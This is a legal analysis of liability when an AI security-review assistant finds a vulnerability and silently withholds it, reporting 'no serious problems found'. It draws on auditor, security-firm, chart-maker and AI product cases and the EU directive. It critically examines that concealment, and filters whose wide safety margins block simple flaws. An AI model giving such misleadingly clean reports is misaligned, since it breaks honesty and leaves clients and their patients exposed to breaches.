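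A year earlier the same court had decided *Re London and General Bank (No 2)*, in which the auditor had found the problem and told the bank's directors in detail that many of its loans were poorly secured. His report to the shareholders said only that the value of the assets depended on realisation, meaning what they would fetch, and the bank paid a dividend it could not afford. The court held him liable. Lord Justice Lindley said that a person with a duty to inform others doesn't fulfil it by telling them just enough to make them ask for more.

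A client whose auditor missed a problem has to prove that a competent auditor would have found it, usually with expert evidence. If the auditor found the problem and left it out, the client can skip that step and argue only that the auditor should have reported it. A knowing omission may also support a fraud claim. American auditing standards also treat the two situations differently. In an ordinary audit of a private company, auditors do not have to search for every weakness in the company's financial controls, but they must report in writing any significant ones they find.

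A New York appeals court applied this idea to a much smaller job in *1136 Tenants' Corp. v. Max Rothenberg & Co.* (1971). The owners of an apartment building paid an accounting firm $600 a year. Their managing agent was stealing from them, and the accountants had a worksheet listing missing invoices but never told the owners. The firm argued that it had agreed only to write up the books. The court found that the firm had agreed to do some auditing, and added that even a bookkeeper who knew the invoices were missing would have had to tell the client. The judgment was about $237,000.

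Silent suppression, in which the system finds a flaw but doesn't report it, resembles the worksheet case, except that nobody at the developer has read the finding. The statement "No serious problems found" is then false. If the developer has instead removed the system's ability to find such flaws, the same statement is literally true, and the clinic would have to argue that a competent reviewer would have found the flaw.

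### Clients and outsiders

A client can sue its auditor for breach of contract and usually for professional negligence too. Lenders and investors who read the audit report have no contract with the auditor, and courts disagree about which of them can sue for negligence.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), an accounting firm had certified that a rubber importer was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. The firm supplied 32 copies of the certified accounts, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. One lender, Ultramares, lent the importer money and lost it. New York's highest court rejected its negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a careless slip would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But the court allowed a new trial on fraud, because an auditor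 who certifies accounts without genuinely believing them may be committing fraud. New York still requires outsiders who sue an auditor for negligence to show a relationship with the auditor that is close to a contractual one.

Section 552 of the second Restatement lets more people sue. Someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business is liable to a limited group whom they mean to guide, or know their client means to guide, in a particular kind of transaction. The auditor need not know their names. Some courts went further. In *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), New Jersey's highest court let any reasonably foreseeable reader of an audit sue, but the state's legislature narrowed that rule in 1995.

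California adopted the section 552 test in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Investors had bought into Osborne Computer shortly before it went bankrupt. The auditors had approved accounts showing a small profit. The investors' expert testified that the company had lost more than $3 million, and that the auditors had found weaknesses in its accounting controls but had not reported them to management. The California Supreme Court still overturned a negligence verdict for the investors. It held that only the client can sue an auditor for ordinary professional negligence, while outsiders must prove fraud or a misrepresentation covered by section 552. It reasoned partly that investors can make their own checks or bargain for protection.

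Under English law, whether the writer of a report owes a duty to someone who relies on it depends partly on the report's purpose. In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), Caparo bought a company whose audited accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when, Caparo alleged, it had made a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor. The law required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise management, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

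### The purpose of the engagement

Purpose also limits what a client can recover. In a 1996 case about property valuations, Lord Hoffmann imagined a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is sound. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have avoided and suffers an injury unrelated to the knee. The doctor is not liable, because the examination concerned only the knee.

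The UK Supreme Court applied this approach in *Manchester Building Society v. Grant Thornton* (2021). The auditors had wrongly told the society that it could use hedge accounting, which would keep swings in the value of certain interest-rate contracts from affecting its accounts. When the mistake was discovered, the society no longer had the capital its regulator required, and it closed the contracts at a cost of about £32.7 million. Lower courts had refused to award most of the loss because they attributed it to movements in interest rates. The Supreme Court allowed the claim because the society had sought the advice to find out whether it could hold the contracts without running short of capital. It halved the damages because the society had also been careless, leaving about £13.4 million.

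If the clinic asks for a security review, a breach is the loss that the review should help it avoid. If it asks the assistant to make the booking page load faster, an English court could treat a later breach like the mountaineer's injury, as a loss outside the scope of the job. But the New York accountants' case supports liability if the model noticed the flaw while doing that job, because the court did not accept a limited assignment as an excuse for keeping quiet about a known problem. The clinic should therefore keep a copy of its exact request.

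### Colonial Bank and its auditor

Auditors tend to face their largest exposure when a client fails. Colonial Bank of Alabama collapsed in August 2009 after a years-long fraud involving a major customer, the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, took over the bank and sued its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

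Judge Barbara Rothstein, who heard the case without a jury, found PwC negligent in December 2017. The faulty audits were for 2003 to 2005 and 2008, according to Accounting Today's *PwC ordered to pay $625M in damages over bank's audit*. She ruled that PwC violated auditing standards because it "did not design its [Colonial Bank] audits to detect fraud" (quoted in The D&O Diary). In July 2018 she awarded the FDIC $625.3 million, rejecting PwC's argument for a limit of $306 million. She found that PwC's negligence was more likely than not the proximate, or legally sufficient, cause of the losses (Carrier Management, 2018). The FDIC had argued that a proper audit in 2003 would have prevented all of them.

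PwC settled for $335 million in March 2019, a little over half the award, and the bank's internal auditor, Crowe Horwath, had already settled for $60 million (FDIC, 2019). Because PwC settled, the ruling remains a single trial judge's decision.

Colonial's own claims failed. Legal Newsline reported that the judge relied on a rule against compensating a party for a wrong it took part in, and on evidence that the bank's employees had interfered with the audits. PwC objected that the FDIC was in effect making it an insurer against a fraud that banking regulators had also missed. The clinic has no dishonest employees, so the defences that defeated Colonial would be of little use against it.

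PwC made its mistake when planning the audit, and a developer also decides at the planning stage what a security review will leave out. But PwC broke a written professional standard, and no comparable standard requires an AI security review to report every flaw it finds. The clinic would therefore have to base its case on the contract, the advertising and ordinary ideas of reasonable care.

### Firms that assess computer security

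Security assessors do almost the same job the clinic wants done. One of them, Trustwave, has faced several lawsuits over breaches at companies it had examined.

*Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc*, a 2016 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, arose from a suit by an operator of 11 casinos that had hired Trustwave in October 2013 to investigate a theft of card data. Affinity alleged that Trustwave declared the malware gone and the breach contained, SecurityWeek reported. Trustwave finished its work in January 2014, and in April testers from Ernst & Young found malware still on the system, according to *Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row* (Trader, 2016). A second investigator concluded that the attacker had reached at least 93 systems. Softpedia's *Casino chain seeks monetary damages in excess of $100,000* quotes Affinity's claim that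 Trustwave "willfully disregarded" evidence of a wider breach. Trustwave denied the allegations.

The judge had to assume that Affinity's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a claim. She let the contract and fraud claims proceed. She also accepted that Trustwave's specialised knowledge could have created a special relationship with Affinity, which was enough to support a claim of constructive fraud. That claim does not require an intent to deceive. She dismissed the gross negligence claim, partly because Affinity had not identified any duty separate from the contract. She also dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim. Delaware law, which applied under the contract, generally allows such a claim for purely financial loss only against a defendant in the business of supplying information, and Affinity had not alleged that Trustwave was. Affinity was free to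 amend its complaint, and Mealey's (2016) reported that it did so that October. No court appears to have decided whether Trustwave did the work badly.

Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, suffered a much bigger loss. Trustwave regularly scanned its network for vulnerabilities and checked each year that it complied with the card industry's security rules. Two insurers paid Heartland $30 million and tried to recover the money from Trustwave, according to the Superior Court of Delaware's summary of their claims in *Trustwave Holdings v. Beazley Ins. Co* (2019). They also sued in Illinois for professional malpractice, as Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reported. The Delaware court dismissed their claims for breach of contract, negligent misrepresentation and gross negligence because they had sued too late. That left only the claims based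 on Trustwave's promises to indemnify Heartland for certain losses if third parties made claims against Heartland.

The flaw was in the Payroll Manager program, on the office side of Heartland's network. Trustwave's scans in August and September 2007 left that program out because the office side was supposed to have no connection to the card data, though it did. A hacker broke in through Payroll Manager in December 2007, and malware later crossed to the payment side and helped steal more than 88 million card numbers. In April 2008, while some of the malware was still undetected, Trustwave certified that Heartland complied with the industry's rules.

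In March 2024 the Delaware court refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. The industry's rules gave Heartland final responsibility for choosing what to scan, but the insurers' expert said Trustwave should have spotted the connection. A Trustwave employee testified that the automated scanner might have missed this kind of flaw anyway. Heartland had told Trustwave about the December break-in as if Heartland had only discovered a vulnerability. One of the contracts stated that Trustwave's services did not guarantee security, but the judge would not treat this as a complete defence because Trustwave had also promised professional and workmanlike service. No trial decision appears to have followed.

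In a third case, an insurer sued Trustwave over a breach at another card processor, Euronet. JD Supra (2016) reported that a Delaware judge found no unwritten "warranty of accuracy" in Trustwave's contracts, and held that they validly disclaimed implied warranties in any case.

The most useful point for the clinic is that Trustwave could still face a claim even though its scan was automated. The judge in the Heartland case treated the scans as Trustwave's own work and asked whether the company had used reasonable care. But these suits mostly concern things that Trustwave allegedly missed or failed to follow up. None involved a scanner that found a flaw and, by design, left it out of the report.

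### Ship inspectors and small fees

A classification society is a private body that inspects ships against its own technical rules and certifies those that pass. *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993) concerned a cruise ship that struck a rock off British Columbia and sank at a pier after water spread between compartments that should have been watertight. The owner sued the society, which had certified the ship for a fee of $85,000, and claimed $264 million.

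A federal appeals court ruled for the society. The court reasoned that a shipowner is responsible for keeping its ship seaworthy and cannot treat a certificate as a guarantee. The owner had wanted the certificate to insure the ship at better rates. The court also saw the huge gap between the fee and the claim as strong evidence that neither side had meant the society to bear such a loss. The judge in the Heartland case reasoned similarly in 2024, warning that security firms would have to raise their prices steeply if every client could treat them as insurers.

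If the clinic pays $20 a month for its assistant, the gap is almost as large as it was in *Sundance*:

| Case | Fee | Amount at stake | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sundance* | $85,000 | $264 million claimed | About 3,100 to 1 | Inspector won |
| Heartland | About $80,000, by the insurers' estimate | $30 million claimed | 375 to 1 | No decision on fault |
| *1136 Tenants'* | $600 a year | About $237,000 awarded | About 400 to 1 | Accountants lost |
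| The clinic (hypothetical) | $240 a year | $600,000 loss | 2,500 to 1 | Open |

Someone who pays a small fee shouldn't expect a long search, but the fee is a poor reason to withhold something already found, because reporting it takes almost no extra work. This may be why the $600 fee did not protect the New York accountants from liability. The developer could still argue that the finding might help attackers, an argument with no equivalent in the accountants' case.

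The argument about the owner's responsibility also has some force, because the clinic chose its booking system and is responsible for its patients' records. But a shipowner employs engineers who can inspect the compartments, while a dental clinic usually has no one who can read code, which is why it asked for the review.

Classification societies sometimes lose, as in *Otto Candies v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai* (2003), where another federal appeals court upheld an award of about $329,000 to the buyer of a ferry. The society had certified the vessel knowing that this particular buyer would rely on the certificate. In the English case *The Nicholas H* (1995), by contrast, a surveyor first called for permanent repairs to a cracked ship, then let it sail with temporary ones, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty, even though its surveyor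 had seen the danger.

### Computer malpractice

The clinic might prefer to sue the developer for malpractice, as it would sue an accountant. A court would then judge the review by professional standards, but courts have mostly refused to treat computing as a profession. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register Corp.* (1979), a business had bought a computer system that failed to do most of what the seller had promised. The trial judge rejected a "new tort called 'computer malpractice'", reasoning that technical complexity and importance to business do not by themselves create greater liability. The buyer still won damages for breach of warranty. Later judges have added that programmers need no licence and answer to no professional body.

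A federal appeals court did uphold a professional standard in *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), where a company had hired an accounting firm to help it choose a computer system. The court relied on the accounting profession's own published standards for consulting work. An AI developer belongs to no such profession. The clinic could still sue for ordinary negligence, but it would not have a ready-made standard to rely on, or the exceptions that some states make for professionals when the loss is purely financial.

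### Chatbots, coding assistants and security scanners

The same model can power a general chatbot, a coding assistant and a product sold as a security scanner, but the developer promises something different with each. If the clinic pastes its code into a general chatbot and asks whether it looks all right, little suggests that the developer agreed to perform a security review. The clinic would have to base its claim on the chatbot's answer, which could still mislead if it said the system had found nothing serious.

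A coding assistant is a closer case. Secure coding is an ordinary part of programming, and a customer who buys a code review tool can reasonably expect it to cover security when asked. The clinic's request would show the purpose of the job, much as the building society's question did in *Manchester*.

A security scanner's name and advertising make its purpose clear before the clinic types anything. The report is the whole product, so the seller would struggle to deny that it is in the business of supplying information, the point Affinity failed to plead. The Mythos 5 scans that Anthropic runs for Enterprise customers fall into this category, although a customer who receives the full list of vulnerabilities has less to complain about. If another company builds the scanner on a developer's model, that company is in the auditor's position. The clinic would be an outsider to the developer and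 would need something like section 552 to hold it liable.

### "This review excludes complex flaws"

Before starting work, auditors protect themselves with an engagement letter, an agreement that sets out what they will examine and what remains the client's job. A developer could attempt the same with an on-screen notice such as "This review excludes complex flaws."

The line would help most after capability removal, because the model really cannot find certain flaws and the clinic has fair notice to look elsewhere. Even then it is vague, because a clinic that can't read code doesn't know whether its flaw is complex. The exclusion also would not cover a simple flaw that the filter removed because of its safety margin.

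The wording is misleading when a tool silently suppresses findings. A reader would think the tool is not very good at finding complex flaws, when in fact it found one and withheld it. The wording describes a limit on the search, but the New York accountants' limited assignment did not excuse their silence about what they had noticed. A developer would be safer placing a notice like this next to the result: "This system withholds some of the vulnerabilities it finds, including serious ones. Have a specialist review the code before you rely on this report." The notice would make the suppression close to a visible refusal, and a clinic that read it could hardly claim to have been reassured by the report.

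A similar sentence deep in the terms of service would be weaker protection, because the clinic would still be looking at a clean report. The auditor in *London and General Bank* gave shareholders a hint, which the court held was not enough. The Heartland ruling also suggests that a general disclaimer of guarantees does not cancel a promise to do the work properly.

The developer has more freedom than an auditor to limit the scope of its review. PwC could not have agreed to ignore fraud and still called its work an audit, because auditing standards set a minimum. AI security reviews have no such minimum, so a developer can sell a narrow review if it describes the review accurately.

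### The clinic's patients and its insurer

The clinic's patients are outsiders who never saw the report. Their claim would almost certainly fail under *Ultramares* because nothing links them to the developer. Section 552 and *Bily* protect people who rely on the information, and the patients could not have relied on a review they did not know existed. Under *Caparo*, a court would ask whether the developer prepared the review for the patients, but the developer prepared it for the clinic. The patients' position would improve if the clinic advertised the result to them with the developer's agreement, for instance through a badge on the booking page, and they chose the clinic because of it. Patients who suffered physical injury could still try the claim based on an undertaking.

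In practice they would sue the clinic, which would then try to recover the cost from the developer. Similarly, banks, card companies and consumers made claims against Heartland, whose insurers paid part of the bill and then pursued Trustwave. Outsiders have also sued Trustwave directly. *Banks Withdraw Lawsuits Against Target and Trustwave* (Larose, 2014) reports that two banks sued both companies after a large breach at the retailer Target, then withdrew their suits because of an erroneous allegation about Trustwave.

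The eventual plaintiff may be the clinic's insurer, since an insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court revived such claims against Blackbaud, a software and data-hosting company that suffered a ransomware attack in 2020. Romero (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court revives insurer claims in Blackbaud ransomware case*, reported that the claims involved payments to 97 policyholders. Blackbaud held the stolen data itself, so the ruling has little bearing on reviewers, but the case shows that insurers will pursue many small losses together. An insurer suing in the clinic's place would have no better claim than the clinic and would face the same contract terms.

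## Whether a system that withholds findings is a defective product

The clinic's patients, and sometimes the clinic, would avoid several of the obstacles of a negligence claim by suing under product liability. Under strict liability, a business that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, no matter how careful the business was. The injured person doesn't need a contract or a special relationship with the seller, and American courts let bystanders sue as well as buyers. Every commercial seller in the chain can be liable, so a software company that resold the assistant could not simply blame the developer.

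But the claimant has to prove that the seller supplied a product and that it was defective. The economic loss rule also applies to strict liability, and would probably bar recovery of most of the clinic's $600,000.

### Mushroom guides and aviation charts

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, alleging that the book described a deadly species wrongly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected their claim. It held that a book's paper and binding are a product, but the ideas printed in it are not. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them.

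A clean security report has something in common with that book. It consists of words, and the clinic comes to harm by believing them.

Courts had already treated aviation charts differently. Jeppesen, a company that turns government flight data into charts for pilots, lost several cases in the 1980s. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the chart showed a complete instrument landing system at the airport in Martinsburg, West Virginia, which had only a partial one. A plane crashed nearby, killing everyone aboard, and a federal appeals court held that the mass-produced chart was a product. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a cargo plane flew into a mountain in Alaska. Jeppesen had accurately copied a landing procedure that the government had designed badly, but the Ninth Circuit upheld a strict liability verdict against the company.

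Two other Jeppesen cases are closer to a withheld finding. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), every number on the chart was correct, but its two drawings of the approach looked as if they shared a scale when they didn't. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985), a company jet struck a hill near Saranac Lake, New York, that the chart didn't mark. A California appeals court held that the trial judge should have let the jury consider strict liability. The clinic could compare its report to the chart in *Fluor*.

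*Winter* accepted the chart cases because a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result its makers intended might also be a product, though that remark did not affect the outcome. The clinic uses the assistant much as a pilot uses a chart, to get a technical answer it cannot easily check.

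The developer could reply that Jeppesen printed thousands of identical charts, while the assistant wrote a single report about the clinic's code. That makes the report look more like a service, and strict liability doesn't cover services. The clinic would have a stronger argument that the product is the model and its filter, which the developer supplies to everyone in the same form.

*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) is less encouraging for plaintiffs. A New Jersey court had released a defendant before trial with the help of an algorithm that estimates how dangerous defendants are. The man allegedly killed Christian Rodgers days later, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the algorithm. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey's statute, partly because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and partly because it supplied information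 and recommendations. An AI developer that sells its assistant could not use the commercial distribution argument, but the argument about information and recommendations would help it. The decision isn't binding precedent, even in New Jersey.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on AI as a product concerns Character.AI, an app whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself, alleging that he had become dependent on the app. The company replied that software is not a tangible good, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to proceed.

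Judge Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. Garcia had complained about sexual messages, but also that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge accepted that the harmful conversations were possible only because of those alleged design defects.

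This distinction should affect how the clinic words its complaint. If the clinic says only that "no serious problems found" was false, it is attacking content, and *Winter* is precedent against it. If it says that the developer built a filter to delete findings without showing users that anything is missing, it is attacking a feature that exists whatever the report says. The developer would answer that the filter can cause harm only through the report, so the claim is still about content. That objection is serious, but Character.AI's missing age checks also did harm only through conversations.

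The ruling is also relevant when a clinic has bought its assistant from another software company. Garcia had sued Google as a maker of component parts, alleging that Character.AI's underlying model was first built at Google and that Google played a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app. Judge Conway let that claim continue, but said that supplying technology similar to what Google had already made public would not have been enough. A developer whose service includes both the model and the hidden filter would plausibly count as a component maker, especially if it helped the software company build the assistant.

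The ruling came at the dismissal stage, so it did not decide whether the app was defective. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that Character.AI had settled. The case therefore ended without a trial, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Soon after the decision, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

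Other judges have allowed similar claims to proceed. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, a case over the death of a teenager who was riding on the outside of a subway train, a New York trial court refused to dismiss product liability and negligence claims about the design of social media companies' algorithms. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo et al., 2026) cites the ruling as a sign that vendors of AI legal-research tools might one day be liable for fabricated cases. According to the paper, courts have no settled product liability doctrine for such failures. A claim over a vulnerability that an AI system withheld would be just as new.

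More rulings should follow. Stan counted over 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs filed 13 more in two days in mid-October. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. California judges are handling many of the private cases together. The allegations in these complaints are still unproven, and most concern what ChatGPT told users rather than findings it withheld.

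### A filter that works as planned

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. The maker is liable for it however careful it was, which makes this the easiest kind of defect to prove. A filter that deletes a vulnerability finding because the developer designed it to is working as intended, so it does not have a manufacturing defect.

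The clinic would have a better argument if the filter removed something the developer meant to allow, such as help with repairing a simple flaw, because it could call the block a departure from the design. However, a developer that sets a wide safety margin expects some of these blocks, so a court would probably treat the error rate as part of the design. A bug that stops a promised notice from appearing is a clearer manufacturing defect, since the developer intended users to see the notice. Even then, courts often analyse software errors as design defects, because every copy of the program contains the same mistake.

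### Comparing the filter with other designs

A design is defective under section 2(b) if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Most American courts decide this by comparing the risks and benefits of the two designs, much as in the Hand formula. The plaintiff usually has to propose the alternative. The clinic has at least four to choose from, including trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a less restricted model.

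| Alternative to silent suppression | What an honest clinic gains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer for everyone | The flaw and a suggested repair | Attackers get the same information |
| Visible refusal | A reason to find another reviewer | Some needless reviews, and attackers learn when the filter has stopped them |
| List of flaws and repairs, without direct use of the model | The flaw and a suggested repair | Checking that customers own the code they submit |
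| Trusted access | A less restricted model | Vetting, which a small clinic might not pass |

Visible refusal is the easiest alternative to defend in court because it leaves the filter in place. The developer cannot plausibly call it impractical, since Fable 5's cyber blocks already work this way. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove that the earlier design was defective, but can use it to show that the repair was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The rule doesn't prevent the clinic from citing other developers' products.

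The cost of visible refusal depends on how often the notice is a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 honest clinics trigger the filter in a year, and 200 of them have a flaw like the dental clinic's. Under silent suppression, all 1,000 receive clean reports, and about 10 suffer a breach (200 × 0.05), at a total cost of $6 million.

Suppose the developer shows a notice instead, and half of the clinics respond by each paying a human reviewer $2,000. The reviews cost $1 million in total and find 100 flaws, which cost $400,000 to repair. The repairs prevent about five breaches, saving $3 million, so the clinics are $1.6 million better off in the first year.

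If only a share *s* of the clinics have a real flaw, the notice pays for itself in the first year when the average saving exceeds the average cost:

$30,000 × s > $2,000 + $4,000 × s

This holds when *s* is above about 7.7%. Over five years, counting at most one breach per clinic, the saving rises to about $135,700 per flaw and the threshold falls to about 1.5%. A developer whose filter blocks a lot of innocent work might therefore argue that a notice would send too many clinics looking for flaws they don't have, but it would need figures from its own systems to prove this.

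The developer could reduce false alarms by showing the notice only when the model has found something and the filter has deleted it. But a thief who pasted in stolen code would learn from that notice that the code contained a flaw worth looking for. A thief would learn much less from a vague notice that appears whenever code touches on security, but honest users would get more false alarms. A court would have to weigh that trade-off, though either notice gives the clinic a warning that it wouldn't get if the finding were silently suppressed.

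California's version of the test is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This would help the clinic's patients because the developer holds the records of attacks, false alarms and blocked requests. *Barker* also lets a plaintiff win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. The California Supreme Court later limited that second test to products whose safety ordinary users can judge from experience. Few people know what a language model should find in source code, but most would expect the system not to withhold what it had found.

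Removing the capability is harder to challenge as a design defect, because the alternative is a model that can find the flaws, which brings back the danger to strangers that the developer was trying to avoid. A patient would probably have to accept that design and argue that the developer should have told users the ability was missing.

### Warning about the flaw or about the tool

Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the lack of them made it not reasonably safe. The clinic could argue that the assistant should have warned it about the flaw in the booking system, or that the developer should have warned it that the assistant withholds some of the flaws it finds. The second argument fits product liability much better.

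Product warnings normally concern the dangers of the seller's own product. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), a sailor died of cancer after working around asbestos on a warship, and his family sued the makers of the ship's pumps and valves. The California Supreme Court held that the makers had no duty to warn about other companies' asbestos parts, even though people used those parts with the pumps and valves. The booking system is likewise another company's product, and the assistant did not make it more dangerous. The argument changes if the assistant wrote the booking system, because the flaw then came from the developer's own product.

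An assistant's silence about some dangers is a property of the assistant. *Laaperi v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1986) involved the same kind of problem. A father had bought a smoke detector that ran on household electricity. A short circuit started a fire in his house and cut the detector's power, and three of his children died without hearing an alarm. A federal appeals court upheld the jury's finding that the sellers should have warned him. Although they couldn't have predicted the fire in that house, they could have told every buyer that an electrical fire might disable the detector.

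The comparison works because people buy a smoke detector so that they can assume there is no fire when it is silent. Someone who knew that the detector might fail during an electrical fire could buy a second one with a battery, and a clinic that knew its assistant withheld some vulnerabilities could hire a human reviewer. The clinic's position is in one way stronger than the father's, because his detector lost power by accident, while the developer designed the assistant to withhold findings.

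A warning about the tool also avoids most of the dual-use problem, because the developer can give every user the same warning without knowing who owns the code. The claim fits the distinction in *Garcia* because it concerns how the developer built the product rather than what one report should have contained.

Developers can fairly object that people soon ignore warnings that appear everywhere, and American courts recognise that too many warnings can hide the important ones. Developers can also point out that they already tell users AI systems make mistakes. But a clinic that reads "AI can make mistakes" will think of errors, not of a system built to keep quiet about a security flaw it found in the clinic's software. The *Laaperi* court rejected a similar argument from Sears, that everyone knows an electrical device stops working when the power goes out. The judges thought a jury could find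 that the average buyer wouldn't connect this with a fire.

The clinic would also have to show that it would have read the warning and acted on it. Under the Restatement's commentary, a safer design is preferable to a warning where it is reasonable. A general warning in the documentation would therefore give only limited protection to a developer that could tell users when the system refuses.

### Learning of the problem after the sale

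Manufacturers discover some dangers only after customers have started using a product. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the company learned that the brakes on some new Buicks were failing and told its dealers to repair them, but did not tell the owners. A car with failed brakes later crushed a mechanic's leg. Michigan's highest court held that General Motors should have warned the owners when it discovered the problem.

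Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller must warn users after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. The duty applies only if the seller knows, or has good reason to know, that the product poses a substantial risk to people or property, and can identify the users, who are presumably unaware of the risk. A warning must also be able to reach them in time for them to act, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the effort.

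Suppose a developer discovers in March that its filter has been deleting simple flaws from security reviews since January, even though the developer meant to report them. It has the email address of every customer who requested a review since then, and could write to all of them: "Reviews between January and March may have left out security problems. Please run them again." Sending the message would cost very little and reveal almost nothing to an attacker, so a developer that kept quiet would have trouble explaining why. It could send the message even if it had deleted customers' code for privacy reasons, because it would not need to know whose code had a flaw.

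A developer would have less reason to notify customers merely because a newer model can find more. Clinics that used Opus 4.8 in June might have received better reviews from Opus 5 in July, but section 10 does not generally require sellers to announce improved products. A developer that adds a hidden filter to an existing service is more exposed to liability. Because it supplies the service continuously, a court might treat each later review as a new supply and require a warning at that point, without relying on section 10. Not every state recognises a duty to warn after sale, and few courts have applied one to software.

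### The new EU directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes liability without fault for defective products and expressly includes software. American judges are still working out whether software counts as a product. The directive applies to products that first reach the EU market after December 8, 2026 (the published text originally gave December 9, but the EU corrected it in May). Fable 5 and the other models on sale in early December therefore fall under the older rules, although a court may treat a substantial later update as a new product.

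Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. But the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude information as such, including the contents of e-books. The EU's Court of Justice reached the same result under the old directive in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A developer could compare a report that omits a finding to the health tip. The claimant would answer that the filter deleted the finding while the software was running, and that the recitals cover damage software causes through its execution.

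A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider what the public at large can expect, given how the product is presented and its foreseeable uses. If the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, they also consider any failure to do so. That factor would weigh heavily against a tool sold as a security scanner, but much less against a general chatbot.

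A warning protects the developer less in Europe than in America, because under European law a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. A scanner that reports "no serious problems found" might therefore still be defective even if its user manual says that it withholds findings. A visible refusal does more than such a warning, because the system then never reports that the clinic's software is safe.

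The directive also lets a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This could include a log of the deleted finding, which would let the court distinguish silent suppression from capability removal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

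The court also presumes that the defect caused the harm if the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. A hacker's contribution to the damage does not reduce the developer's liability, but the injured person's own fault can. The developer cannot exclude its liability by contract. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under its control, but not if it built the filter on purpose.

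### Who could recover in Europe

Only a natural person, not a company, can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work at all. So the dental clinic would probably recover nothing.

| Loss after the breach | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's lost income and the cost of notifying patients | No | The loss is purely financial, and a company cannot claim |
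| The clinic's deleted appointment records | No | The clinic used the data for work |
| A self-employed dentist's X-ray machine | No | The dentist used it only for work |
| A patient's leaked records | Not by themselves | A leak is a privacy harm, which falls under data protection law |
| A patient's medically recognised psychological illness after the leak | Possibly | Personal injury includes damage to psychological health |
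| A patient's allergic reaction after an attacker altered the records | Yes, if the patient proves the rest of the claim | It is a physical injury |

The rules differ for property and data. If a self-employed dentist used a laptop both for work and at home, damage to the laptop could count, but the loss of any files used even partly for work would not.

A patient is in a far better position here than under the auditor cases. Suppose the attacker deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's file, and the dentist then prescribes penicillin. The patient would not need to have read the security report or known that it existed. The difficult part would be showing that the attacker used the suppressed flaw and that the clinic would have repaired it if it had known about it.

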